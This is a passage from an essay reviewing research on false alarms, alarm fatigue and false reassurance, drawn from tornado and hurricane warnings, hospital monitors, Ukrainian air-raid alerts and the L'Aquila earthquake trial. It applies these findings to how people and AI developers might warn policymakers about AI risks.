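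The students who received the extra false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings. Lowering the false-alarm ratio slightly did not significantly improve compliance, and lowering it a lot made decisions worse, presumably because the aid then gave no warning on nights when salting was worthwhile. Adding the chance of a freeze to the advice helped more than cutting false alarms did.

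A cry-wolf effect is hard to distinguish from good judgement, even in the laboratory. To produce 11 more recommendations, the aid had to advise salting on nights when a freeze was less likely. Nine of the 11 were false alarms, so a student who ignored all of them would have saved $11,000 on salt and paid $10,000 in penalties. But the group's decisions got worse overall, so the students were not just ignoring bad advice.

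### An experiment with both kinds of error

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested the effects of missed alarms as well as false ones. Its 2,000 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom, played through ten seasons, each either normal or extreme. They began each season with 500 points and would lose them all in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Each season they saw a forecast, which included a warning if the predicted chance of an extreme season was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection. The computer later picked one season to count and drew a random price for it. Players who had bid at least that much got protection at the drawn price, so they had no reason to understate or exaggerate what it was worth to them.

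One group saw accurate forecasts. A second saw forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, with false alarms in 48% of its first nine seasons. A third saw forecasts that often understated the danger, with misses in 47%. In the tenth season, all three groups received accurate forecasts, though nobody told them so. Their average bids that season, in points, were as follows.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | After no warning |
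|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 330 | 170 |
| **Prone to false alarms** | 305 | 170 |
| **Prone to misses** | 349 | 202 |

The cry-wolf effect is the difference between bids of 330 in the first group and 305 in the second, a fall of about 8%. Players in the second group had experienced roughly three more false alarms, so each extra false alarm reduced their bids by about 2.4%. However, the effect lasted, with false alarms in the first three seasons lowering bids in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the seventh to ninth.

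An 8% fall is very small considering how bad the warnings were. By design, an extreme season followed only about 43% of the second group's warnings, compared with 72% of the first group's. A player who had worked this out and wanted only to maximise average winnings would have bid about 215 points instead of 360. Nine seasons are not enough to learn the odds exactly, but players still underreacted to the false alarms, cutting their bids by only about a sixth as much as the record justified.

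Players who had experienced many misses bid more than the first group, whether or not a warning was given. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected them to lose faith in the forecasts generally and pay less attention to warnings. The researchers suggest that these players had concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. The players also paid less attention to the stated probability once a warning came, which could lead them to spend too much when the danger was only moderately likely.

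In the cost-loss rule, *M* stands for the harm that follows when a miss lowers a warner's credibility. This experiment suggests that a miss may make people more ready to act on the next warning but less willing to relax when there isn't one. But Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a survey by Ripberger and others in which people who thought forecasters missed more tornadoes trusted warnings less and were less inclined to act on them. The survey asked about hypothetical warnings, whereas the players in the experiment had money at stake. Neither result establishes what happens after a miss that kills people.

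### The sirens in Carnation

The strongest reports of a cry-wolf effect come from a town where every alarm has been false. Carnation, Washington, has just over 2,000 residents and lies downstream of a 200-foot dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town. Operators test the warning siren every Wednesday at noon, and residents learn as children to leave at once if it sounds at any other time.

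In July 2020, the siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Families fled and the roads jammed, until word spread that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. According to Nautilus, seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor described driving to the evacuation site when the siren sounded and finding that nobody else came. Collienne Becker, a resident who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

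Nobody counted how many people left after each alarm, and the director of the town's senior centre said the episode had made it better prepared. Still, it isn't surprising that residents stopped trusting the siren, because faulty equipment and a careless crew had set it off regardless of the dam's condition. Tornado forecasters are often wrong too, but most people understand that a warning at least means a bad storm is nearby.

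### Evidence against the effect

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of the tornado survey studies, did not find the result that Trainor and colleagues reported. It used four surveys covering a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the person took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their estimates of the local false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio.

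People who thought the false alarm ratio was higher were more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. Residents who follow warnings closely might notice more false alarms and act on more warnings, which would explain the first finding even if false alarms discouraged everybody a little.

Hurricanes are useful for studying this question because the same people often face several evacuation orders in a short time. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran and found that 42% of those in South Carolina had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, even though the first evacuation had proved unnecessary (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

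Fran was the stronger storm, so this rise doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Without the false alarm over Bertha, perhaps 65% would have left. A better test is how many people left for Bertha but stayed for Fran. Dow says that 76% made the same choice both times. If all these percentages cover the same people, about 21% left only for Fran and 3% left only for Bertha. Even if all of that 3% stayed for Fran because they had lost faith in the warnings, the effect would have been small.

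Dow and Cutter also asked residents whether they would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21% said no and 48% said it depended. Only a few of those who said no blamed earlier false alarms, and 81% of them had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran. They mostly thought their homes were safe.

Baker, a hurricane researcher at Florida State University, found that nearly all people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane will leave again when another threatens. His clearest example comes from Panama City Beach, Florida, in 1985. Officials evacuated the town for Hurricane Elena, which stalled and veered away. They let people return, then ordered them out again when the storm turned back, but it hit Mississippi instead. Hurricane Kate forced a third evacuation later that year. Baker told the New York World, in a story republished by MintPress News, that the share of people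 who left was "almost exactly the same in all three storms".

New York's experience was less reassuring. In 2011, the city ordered evacuations for Hurricane Irene, which was weaker than officials had feared. When Sandy approached a year later, about 6,100 people used the city's emergency shelters, compared with 9,600 during Irene. One Staten Island family evacuated for Irene and came home to find their house had been burgled. They stayed home for Sandy, and the flood killed the father and a daughter.

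Shelter numbers are weak evidence because only a small fraction of the 375,000 people in the evacuation zone used the shelters in either storm. The burglary also gave the family a reason to stay that was unrelated to the forecast. Robert Meyer of the Wharton School, who had surveyed residents before both storms, found no difference in routine preparations such as buying food and water. His team had not finished analysing the evacuation data when the story appeared.

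### Why the findings differ

False alarms seem to affect even people who hardly notice them, and it is unclear how. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. These ratings did not predict whether people took protective action, but the actual ratio did.

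Part of the explanation may be that false alarms can be infrequent even where most warnings are false. Someone who has heard three tornado warnings in ten years, two of them false, can truthfully say that false alarms are rare where they live, even though 67% of the warnings were false. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning has proved false, so people have to judge for themselves, and their judgement can differ from the official record. If a tornado touches down at the far end of the warned area, the service counts a hit, but a family that spent half an hour in the basement and saw nothing may count a false alarm.

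Another possibility is that false alarms are not responsible for the difference between counties. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that people who live in places with different false alarm records also differ in income, attitudes to risk and how much danger they face. Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. The team avoided this problem by assigning the false alarms in an experiment, and found a real but small effect.

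The studies also measure different things. Dow and Cutter asked people about the next hurricane, and Ripberger's team asked about a hypothetical tornado, so both measured intentions. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done, but people may remember being more prudent than they were, and a survey can't include those who died. Simmons and Sutter avoided both problems by counting deaths and injuries, but had to infer how people behaved.

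Casualty figures may also reflect delays that surveys miss. A person who spends five minutes checking whether a tornado warning is real and then goes to the basement will tell an interviewer that they took shelter. If the tornado arrives after four minutes, the delay can kill them. Becker described this kind of delay in response to the siren in Carnation. An hour spent checking matters less to people who have a day or two to get away from a hurricane, which might help explain why false alarms seem to do less harm to hurricane evacuations than to tornado safety.

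Small samples also make small effects hard to detect. Dow and Cutter interviewed 271 people in South Carolina, and a percentage from a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points. A survey that size could miss a cry-wolf effect of three or four points, which could still lead to deaths on a crowded coast.

Experience of real disasters probably matters most. Lim told Nautilus that the way people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to tornadoes may not reliably predict how they would respond to a warning of an unprecedented dam failure. Hurricanes often threaten the coast around Panama City Beach, and when Elena missed the town, residents could see what it did to Mississippi. By contrast, New York had gone more than two decades without a major hurricane warning before Irene, and Carnation's dam had never failed.

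A simple calculation shows why a false alarm should make people trust the next warning less. Suppose an audience doesn't know whether a new warner is reliable, with half of their warnings coming true, or unreliable, with only one in ten coming true. If the audience considers both equally likely, it should give the first warning a 30% chance of being right. If that warning proves false, the chance that the warner is reliable falls from 50% to 36%, and the audience should give the next warning a 24% chance of being right. After a second false alarm, it should give the next warning a 19% chance.

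Suppose the same warner has already been right five times and wrong five times. The audience can be more than 99% sure that the warner is reliable, and should give the next warning a nearly 50% chance of being right. One more false alarm lowers that chance by about a fifth of a percentage point. The same mistake by a warner without a record lowers it about 30 times as much.

The calculation also shows how a gradual loss of trust can lead to a sudden loss of response. Someone who acts only when the danger seems more than 20% likely will respond to the first warning (30%) and the second (24%) but ignore the third (19%). A researcher who studied only the responses to the first two warnings would find no cry-wolf effect.

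### What this means for AI warnings

People who warn about AI acceleration are more like a warner with no track record, because their audience has few confirmed events to learn from. Some of their warnings have arguably come true, including the prediction that AI would speed up AI research. But legislators can't see this for themselves, as they could a flooded street, and have to learn it from partly redacted assessments.

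This makes an early false alarm more harmful than it would be for a weather service, though perhaps not by enough to justify withholding many warnings. In the calculation above, the first false alarm lowers belief in the next warning by six percentage points. Suppose that people's willingness to act falls by the same amount and that, as in the earlier example, acting costs 1, the avoidable loss is 100, and there is a one-in-five chance that another such danger will arise and the warner will warn of it. *K* is then about 1.2, and the warning threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. If the audience is a single minister who will act only when belief is above 20%, a false alarm that lowers belief from 24% to 19% does far more harm, because the minister will not act on the next warning.

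The hurricane studies may also be too reassuring a guide to AI warnings, because people can easily check hurricane warnings. In Dow's survey, 15% to 18% of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow reported that government officials had lost significant credibility, but people kept evacuating because they could follow the storm's track and strength for themselves. Legislators cannot check confidential evidence about AI, so losing trust in whoever holds it is more likely to keep them from acting.

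Tornado warnings concern a small area for a short time, and most people forget the ones that come to nothing. AI warners will not have that advantage either, because their warnings come from named people and companies, remain in print, and have critics who are keen to point out when they fail. Those critics may count some warnings as failures when the warners would not. When a developer warns about its own technology, people may also suspect a commercial motive and treat a failed forecast as a lie.

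When a correct warning comes long before the danger, people may also decide it was false before the danger arrives. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research by Simmons and Sutter in which tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado soon after the warning conclude it was a false alarm and leave their shelters. If people can dismiss a tornado warning within minutes, someone who warns of a danger two years away should expect some of the audience to call it a false alarm within months.

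## How repeated alarms wear down response even when they are accurate

People can believe every warning they hear and still stop responding. Alarm fatigue is a drop in response caused by the number or duration of alarms, whether or not they were accurate. The cry-wolf effect, by contrast, depends on false alarms. If a siren sounded every night for two months and an attack followed every time, residents would have no reason to distrust it, but some would probably start staying in bed.

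Disbelief and fatigue need different remedies. More accurate warnings, or a frank explanation of a false alarm, may win back people who have stopped believing the alarms. People who are tired of alarms need fewer of them, shorter ones, or an easy way to tell which are serious. Treating one problem can make the other worse. For example, sending three messages to explain last month's false alarm may restore some trust, but it also gives everyone three more messages to read.

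### Alarms in hospitals

The term "alarm fatigue" is most common in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure or oxygen level looks abnormal. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

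Nurse researchers on the team checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues also describe a death that drew wide publicity in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

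An alarm can be accurate without requiring any action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms correctly reflected the child's condition, but only 12.9% required action. On an ordinary ward, 1% did. The team also timed how long nurses took to check on a child when an alarm sounded with no staff in the room, and compared this with the number of alarms needing no action that the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

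| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ward |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 29** | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| **30 to 79** | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| **80 or more** | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

Response declined steeply in intensive care. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses there answered three-quarters of alarms within 18 minutes when there had been few earlier alarms, but took up to 58 minutes to answer the same share when there had been 80 or more.

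This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it has other possible explanations. Sicker children set off more alarms and also keep their nurses busier, and the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload. The nurses may also have been using good judgement. If a child's last 80 alarms needed no action, the next one probably won't either. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) covered 100 more patients. According to HealthDay, only half of 1% of more than 11,000 alarms were important, and slow responses endangered none of the patients. Bonafide said the nurses were doing a great job of predicting which alarms would matter. Their responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, which looks more like alarm fatigue, although nurses also get tired for other reasons and learn more about their patients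 as the shift goes on.

Staff can also keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms while letting the others wait. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. The team estimated that an extra 120 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by about one second for the most severe alarms and 25 seconds for the less severe ones.

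The researchers couldn't tell how many of the alarms were false, and one nurse they interviewed compared the constant noise to the boy who cried wolf. Most hospital research has trouble separating the effect of repetition from the effect of false alarms, because the units with the most alarms also have many useless ones. Some staff do distinguish the two. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said the computer alerts at their hospital caused no fatigue because they were so poor that nobody relied on them.

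### Attempts to reduce hospital alarms

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial. Many hospitals put pressure pads on beds and chairs to alert staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Eighteen wards in Melbourne switched, on randomly chosen dates, to using few or none of these alarms.

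Wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days than under their usual practice. The data narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 2.00, the largest that the hospitals' representatives had agreed to accept. Wards that tried to eliminate the alarms had an estimated 0.90 more falls, and the true increase could have been as high as 3.68. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. The trial shows that a hospital can probably use fewer alarms safely. It does not show whether doing so relieves alarm fatigue, because it measured falls and not how quickly nurses answered the remaining alarms.

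Hospitals can also keep the monitors and change their settings. According to the review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, Clemenson and Tellson adjusted heart and breathing rate limits by 15% and cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, without putting patients at risk. But Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in their intensive care unit.

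In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) placed a laminated card under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit to remind nurses to check the alarm settings. After 15 days, response times were 15% to 23% shorter and nurses reported less fatigue, while three comparison units barely changed. Repeated alarms fell by only about a tenth, so the faster responses may have come mostly from renewed attention. Because the study was short and tested the card in only one unit, it's unclear whether the improvement would last once nurses got used to the card.

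### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Wartime alerts are better for separating fatigue from distrust, because some places hear many more alerts than others and researchers can check how often an attack followed. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines 3,256 airstrike alerts from between March and September 2022. People received them through a phone app, social media and ordinary sirens. Each alert named a region, and a second message said when the alert was over, typically about an hour later.

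The researchers combined the alerts with location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of the mobile devices in Ukraine. For every alert, they measured how far phones in the region moved each minute, from 10 minutes before it to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert and rose sharply after it, so the alert itself probably caused the rise. The rise was large from March through June but much smaller from July to September.

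In the first months, people's phones dropped in altitude after an alert, but by the later months this change had shrunk to almost nothing. A switch from distant shelters to the basements of their own buildings therefore doesn't explain why people moved less, because their phones would still have gone down.

People might also have stayed indoors and followed the "rule of two walls", which advises keeping at least two walls between yourself and the outside. To test this, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked only at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home, and then only at phones that kept moving. Response declined almost identically in both groups. Officials had also been publicising the rule since mid-March, when people were still running for shelter. The test is imperfect because someone at work can also stand behind two walls, and choosing phones that kept moving leaves out anyone who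 stopped to take cover.

False alarms might also have made people distrust the alerts, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The team compared areas with higher and lower rates of false alarms over the previous 14 days, and then over shorter periods. If distrust explained the decline, response should have fallen less where the alerts had been more accurate, but it fell by about the same amount in both groups. This is stronger evidence against distrust than a hospital study can offer, although even the areas with more accurate alerts had some false alarms, and people may judge the system by national news as well as local events.

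The researchers compared people by how much time their area had spent under alert in the previous 21 days. In March and April, people with more exposure responded about as strongly as people with less. In later months, response fell in both groups, but more in the group with more exposure. The researchers concluded that alarm fatigue was the main reason for the decline.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the comparison. The researchers describe the extra decline among the more exposed as marginal, and the less exposed group declined too. Part of the decline may come from people learning that even an accurate alert rarely means they will be hurt. If a missile hits a region of a million people and injures ten, the alert was correct, but 999,990 people have learned that they could have stayed where they were. Someone who has come through 100 accurate alerts unharmed may reasonably decide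 that the trip to the shelter isn't worth it. The remedy would be to alert smaller areas, because making regional alerts more accurate or less frequent would not change that person's odds of being hit during one.

Even with the decline, the alerts prevented many casualties. Van Dijcke and colleagues used data from the early months to estimate how strongly movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties. From this they calculated that there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties if nobody had moved after the alerts, equal to 45% of the casualties that did occur. If people would have sheltered to some extent without alerts, the figure is 1,269, or 35%. On these estimates, the alerts prevented about 31% or 26% of the casualties that would have occurred without them. The team also estimated that 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people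 had kept responding as they did at first. All these estimates assume that the association between movement and safety was causal and stayed the same as the war changed.

People also responded more when they were given a new reason to. Before certain public holidays, the government broadcast nationwide messages about credible intelligence of Russian attacks. The response to local alerts on those days was about 50% stronger than to similar alerts in the same period, even though people were receiving more messages in total. So the number of messages is only part of the problem, and an extra message can help if it explains why the danger is higher that day. Response also varied with distance from the front line, and was about half as strong for phones 275 km further away.

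### Evacuation messages in Chile

Alarm fatigue took months to appear in Ukraine. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may have set in within a day during the wildfires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. The researchers used records from about 580,000 phones to count how many were connected to each mast, and treated a drop as a sign that people had left.

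The first evacuation message went out at 16:45 on February 2. Around that time, average connections per mast in the warned areas reached 658, one and a half times the usual number, then fell to 132 within about an hour and a half. More messages followed that evening while connections were recovering. The first message the next morning had no visible effect on the average, and the effect in warned areas, estimated with a statistical model, was about a tenth of the previous day's.

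Elejalde and colleagues interpret this as possible alarm fatigue, but their own data cast some doubt on that. People in areas that received their first message on the second day also responded weakly, although no earlier message had targeted their area. The fire itself may also explain part of the response to the first message. Phone activity was already rising before the message arrived, which suggests that people had seen the danger and were calling each other.

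Areas that received no message emptied too. On the team's index, 0 means the usual number of phones and −1 means none. In high-income areas, the index fell to −0.93 with the message and −0.81 without it. In low-income areas, it fell to −0.87 with the message and −0.47 without it, so the message seems to have made more difference there. Damaged masts or a crowded network could also account for some of the lost connections.

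In the Chilean study, the first message coincided with a huge response and a later one with hardly any, but the study can't show that repetition caused the drop. The Ukrainian evidence is stronger because it covers thousands of alerts and compares people who had heard different numbers of them.

### What alarm fatigue about AI would look like

Alarm fatigue about AI would mean that people had begun to do less about the warnings even though they still thought them accurate. A poll showing that fewer people worry about AI wouldn't establish this, because some may have stopped worrying after hearing good arguments that the danger is small. A better test would follow the Ukrainian example and compare how much two groups do in response to the next warning, where both consider AI warnings equally accurate but one has heard far more of them.

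The public mostly hears general warnings, in open letters, interviews and statements by company leaders. A weaker response to these is hard to define, because most people who hear them have no immediate way to protect themselves. They might stop reading the articles, or stop asking candidates about the subject. Successive AI warnings have reached growing audiences, but those audiences could still be tiring of them.

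AI warnings also have no all-clear. A Ukrainian alert usually ends within a few hours, and response fell further where people had spent longer under alert. A warning that AI may become dangerous within a few years stays in force throughout that period. But a few headlines a week are far less frequent than an alarm every eight minutes, so the public could probably hear many more warnings before repetition alone reduced response as much as it has in hospitals.

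Suppose six AI developers each send a regulator five notices a month about new test results, and only one of the 30 requires a decision. Even if all 30 are accurate, the important one could wait for weeks. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons doctors might overlook computer alerts. They may have too much work to sort the informative alerts from the rest, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert again and again. More staff would help a regulator with the first problem, but the second would require developers to stop sending notices that repeat the last one.

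A notice can also reach the right person while they are busy with something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a doctor described opening a patient's record for one specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. An official preparing next year's budget may do the same with a notice about a model's research abilities, particularly if they have no power over the model. Developers could agree on a severity scale and reserve the top level for findings that call for a decision. The Swedish figures suggest that people can keep responding quickly to top-level alerts even when the total number of alerts is high, provided that senders don't use that level for everything.

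Fatigue changes the calculation of when to warn, because accurate warnings contribute to it as well as false ones. In the cost-loss rule, *K* was the harm done to later warnings by a false alarm. Let *A* be the harm done to them by the mere addition of one more warning, whether right or wrong. Warning is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *A* + *K*)/(*B* + *K* + *M*)

In the earlier example, where a *K* of 1.2 gave a threshold of about 2%, an *A* of 2 would raise the threshold to about 4%. For a holder whose audience rarely hears from anyone, *A* is close to zero. But different warners often share an audience, so when one of them tires it, some of the harm falls on the others. A developer that sends a regulator dozens of routine notices may mainly harm an outside evaluator who has something urgent to report.

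There is very little direct evidence about alarm fatigue in either audience, and nobody has measured *A* for AI. Nurses and Ukrainian civilians heard alarms far more often than most people hear about AI, and they knew what to do in response to each one. The risk seems greatest for officials who receive frequent, similar notices. A holder who has not yet warned anybody has hardly any reason to stay silent because of it.

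## The L'Aquila earthquake and the trial of its scientific advisers

In early 2009, a local man had raised false alarms about earthquakes in the Italian city of L'Aquila, but many residents still took him seriously. This was the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, and it was a problem for officials. The authorities responded by telling people that they were in no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and one official of manslaughter, though higher courts cleared the scientists. The failure at L'Aquila was false reassurance, a statement made without adequate grounds that there is little danger, rather than a false alarm or simply a miss.

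### From the first tremors to the earthquake

A swarm of small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in December 2008 and grew more active in January, when some schools evacuated. As Jordan (2013) recounts in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, then began predicting earthquakes. He had built detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and took changes in its level as a sign of a coming earthquake. The media reported his predictions widely, and some people left their towns. At least two were false alarms, and there is no hard evidence that he gave the public or the authorities a valid prediction of the April earthquake.

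After the disaster, the Italian government set up the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of ten scientists chaired by Jordan, to review what forecasters can do. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), found no convincing evidence that radon or any other signal reveals when a large earthquake is about to happen. Researchers tend to publish the cases where a signal came before an earthquake, and often don't record how the signal behaves when no earthquake follows. Without that record, nobody can calculate the method's false alarm rate.

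Government scientists told Giuliani that nobody had a validated way to predict earthquakes, that swarms were common in the area, and that a larger earthquake remained improbable. They were right, but people went on worrying. On March 30, a stronger tremor of magnitude 4.1 shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. In a wiretapped phone call before the meeting, Bertolaso told a local official that it would be "more of a media operation" meant to reassure the public. He said the experts would explain that 100 tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and prevented a damaging earthquake.

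That theory is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so 100 tremors of magnitude 4 release less than 4% of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake. One earthquake can also trigger another, so a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely.

The experts were more careful at the meeting on March 31. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, the minutes record the volcanologist Franco Barberi as saying there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors a precursor of a strong earthquake. Jordan's English version has "a sure predictor" instead of "a precursor". Small tremors are certainly not a *sure* predictor, but a resident who heard that they were not a precursor could easily conclude that they meant nothing.

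Bernardo De Bernardinis, an engineer and the department's deputy head, went much further. In a television interview, he said scientists had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". He also went along with the suggestion that people could calm themselves with a glass of wine. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that De Bernardinis recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, but that it aired afterwards. Viewers would naturally have assumed he was passing on what the experts had just concluded.

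Shortly before 11 p.m. on April 5, a tremor of magnitude 3.9 shook the city, and another followed after midnight. People in the area traditionally spend the night outside after a strong tremor, and some did so. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed whether to go out with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter. He remembered hearing that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m., the magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their apartment building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

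### What the experts could have known

Seismologists distinguish a prediction, which says that an earthquake will or won't happen at a certain place and time, from a forecast, which gives a probability. They can't make reliable predictions, but they can make useful forecasts because earthquakes cluster. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2010), however, Jordan and Jones report that fewer than one in ten earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one within three days and 10 km, and that fewer than half of large earthquakes have such a foreshock. An official who raised an alarm after every earthquake would have a false alarm ratio above 90% and still miss more than half of the large ones.

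Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake near L'Aquila significantly, perhaps as much as a hundredfold. He also estimates that, a week before the disaster, raising an alarm would have been over 100 times as likely to prove wrong as not raising one, which puts the probability of a large earthquake below 1%. If the chance in an ordinary week were one in 20,000, for example, a hundredfold increase would make it one in 200, and 199 out of 200 such weeks would still pass without a large earthquake.

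Increases of this size are not unusual. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) describes a model that put the rate of earthquakes in the area at about 100 times the long-term average after a magnitude 7.4 foreshock of the great Japanese earthquake of 2011.

A week before the meeting in L'Aquila, California's earthquake advisory council had used probabilities to describe a similar situation. On March 24, 2009, a swarm near the southern end of the San Andreas fault produced a magnitude 4.8 tremor, and the council met by telephone three and a half hours later. It said that the probability of a major earthquake on the fault might have risen to between 1% and 5% over the next several days, and would then fall quickly. The usual probability was about one in 40,000 per day, or one in 10,000 over four days, so this was an increase of 100 to 500 times. No major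 earthquake followed, which was still the most likely outcome under the council's estimate.

The council used a scale that the state had adopted for the fault in the early 1990s, based on the probability of a major earthquake within three days.

| Level | Three-day probability | What had happened by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 0.1% to 1% | Reached in most years, with no action taken |
| **C** | 1% to 5% | Reached several times, including in March 2009 |
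| **B** | 5% to 25% | Reached twice |
| **A** | Above 25% | Never reached |

On this scale, the L'Aquila swarm would probably have been at level D, where Californian officials routinely did nothing. It's therefore hard to argue that the Italian experts should have raised an alarm, but that doesn't excuse telling people that the probability was zero. The Californian system also had flaws. The state issued a formal advisory after a swarm in 2001, but not after one in 2009 that was stronger and closer to the fault.

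At L'Aquila, a large earthquake was unlikely but much more likely than usual. The authorities told the public only that it was unlikely. Jordan blames this partly on Giuliani, whose predictions led the authorities to address a yes-or-no question, whether a large earthquake was coming. They could not answer it, and in trying to calm people they said something that many residents understood as no.

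### The charge and the first judgment

In June 2010, prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter, saying they had carried out a "generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and given incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. The prosecutors did not argue that anyone should have known an earthquake would strike on April 6. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, and some of them assumed that the seven were accused of failing to do so.

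The defendants were De Bernardinis, Barberi, the geophysicists Enzo Boschi and Claudio Eva, the seismologist Giulio Selvaggi, and the engineers Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce. On October 22, 2012, after a 13-month trial, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than prosecutors had requested. He also banned them from public office for life and ordered provisional damages of more than €7 million. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that Billi later gave 943 pages of reasons, in which he wrote that the defendants' guilt was "particularly high" and that their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation made it worse.

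To prove manslaughter, the prosecutors had to show that a meeting of experts had caused people to die in their homes six days later. They argued that the experts assessed the risk badly, that this led officials to reassure the public, and that the reassurance led 29 of the victims to stay indoors when they would otherwise have gone out. The last step was the hardest to prove because the people who had decided to stay indoors were dead. Much of the evidence came from relatives and friends, who recalled years later what the victims had said.

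Crispi (2018) calls this problem "psychic causation" in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, meaning that one person causes an event by influencing another's mind. Billi approached it through social representations, an idea from social psychology about how communities come to share a picture of something unfamiliar. If people learn about earthquakes largely from the authorities, a reassuring official statement can change how a whole town behaves, but this theory can't establish why a particular person stayed in bed.

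The day after the verdict, a reporter who had covered the trial for *Nature* wrote about it in *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, published by Science in the net. The reporter did not think that science had been on trial, but was not convinced that the evidence proved beyond reasonable doubt that the 29 victims would have lived if the defendants had acted differently. The prosecution had also changed its account of De Bernardinis, first presenting him as having helped to stage a meeting whose outcome was fixed in advance, and later as a victim of the seismologists' superficial advice. If officials had already decided what to say, the experts' advice can't have led them to say it.

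### The appeals

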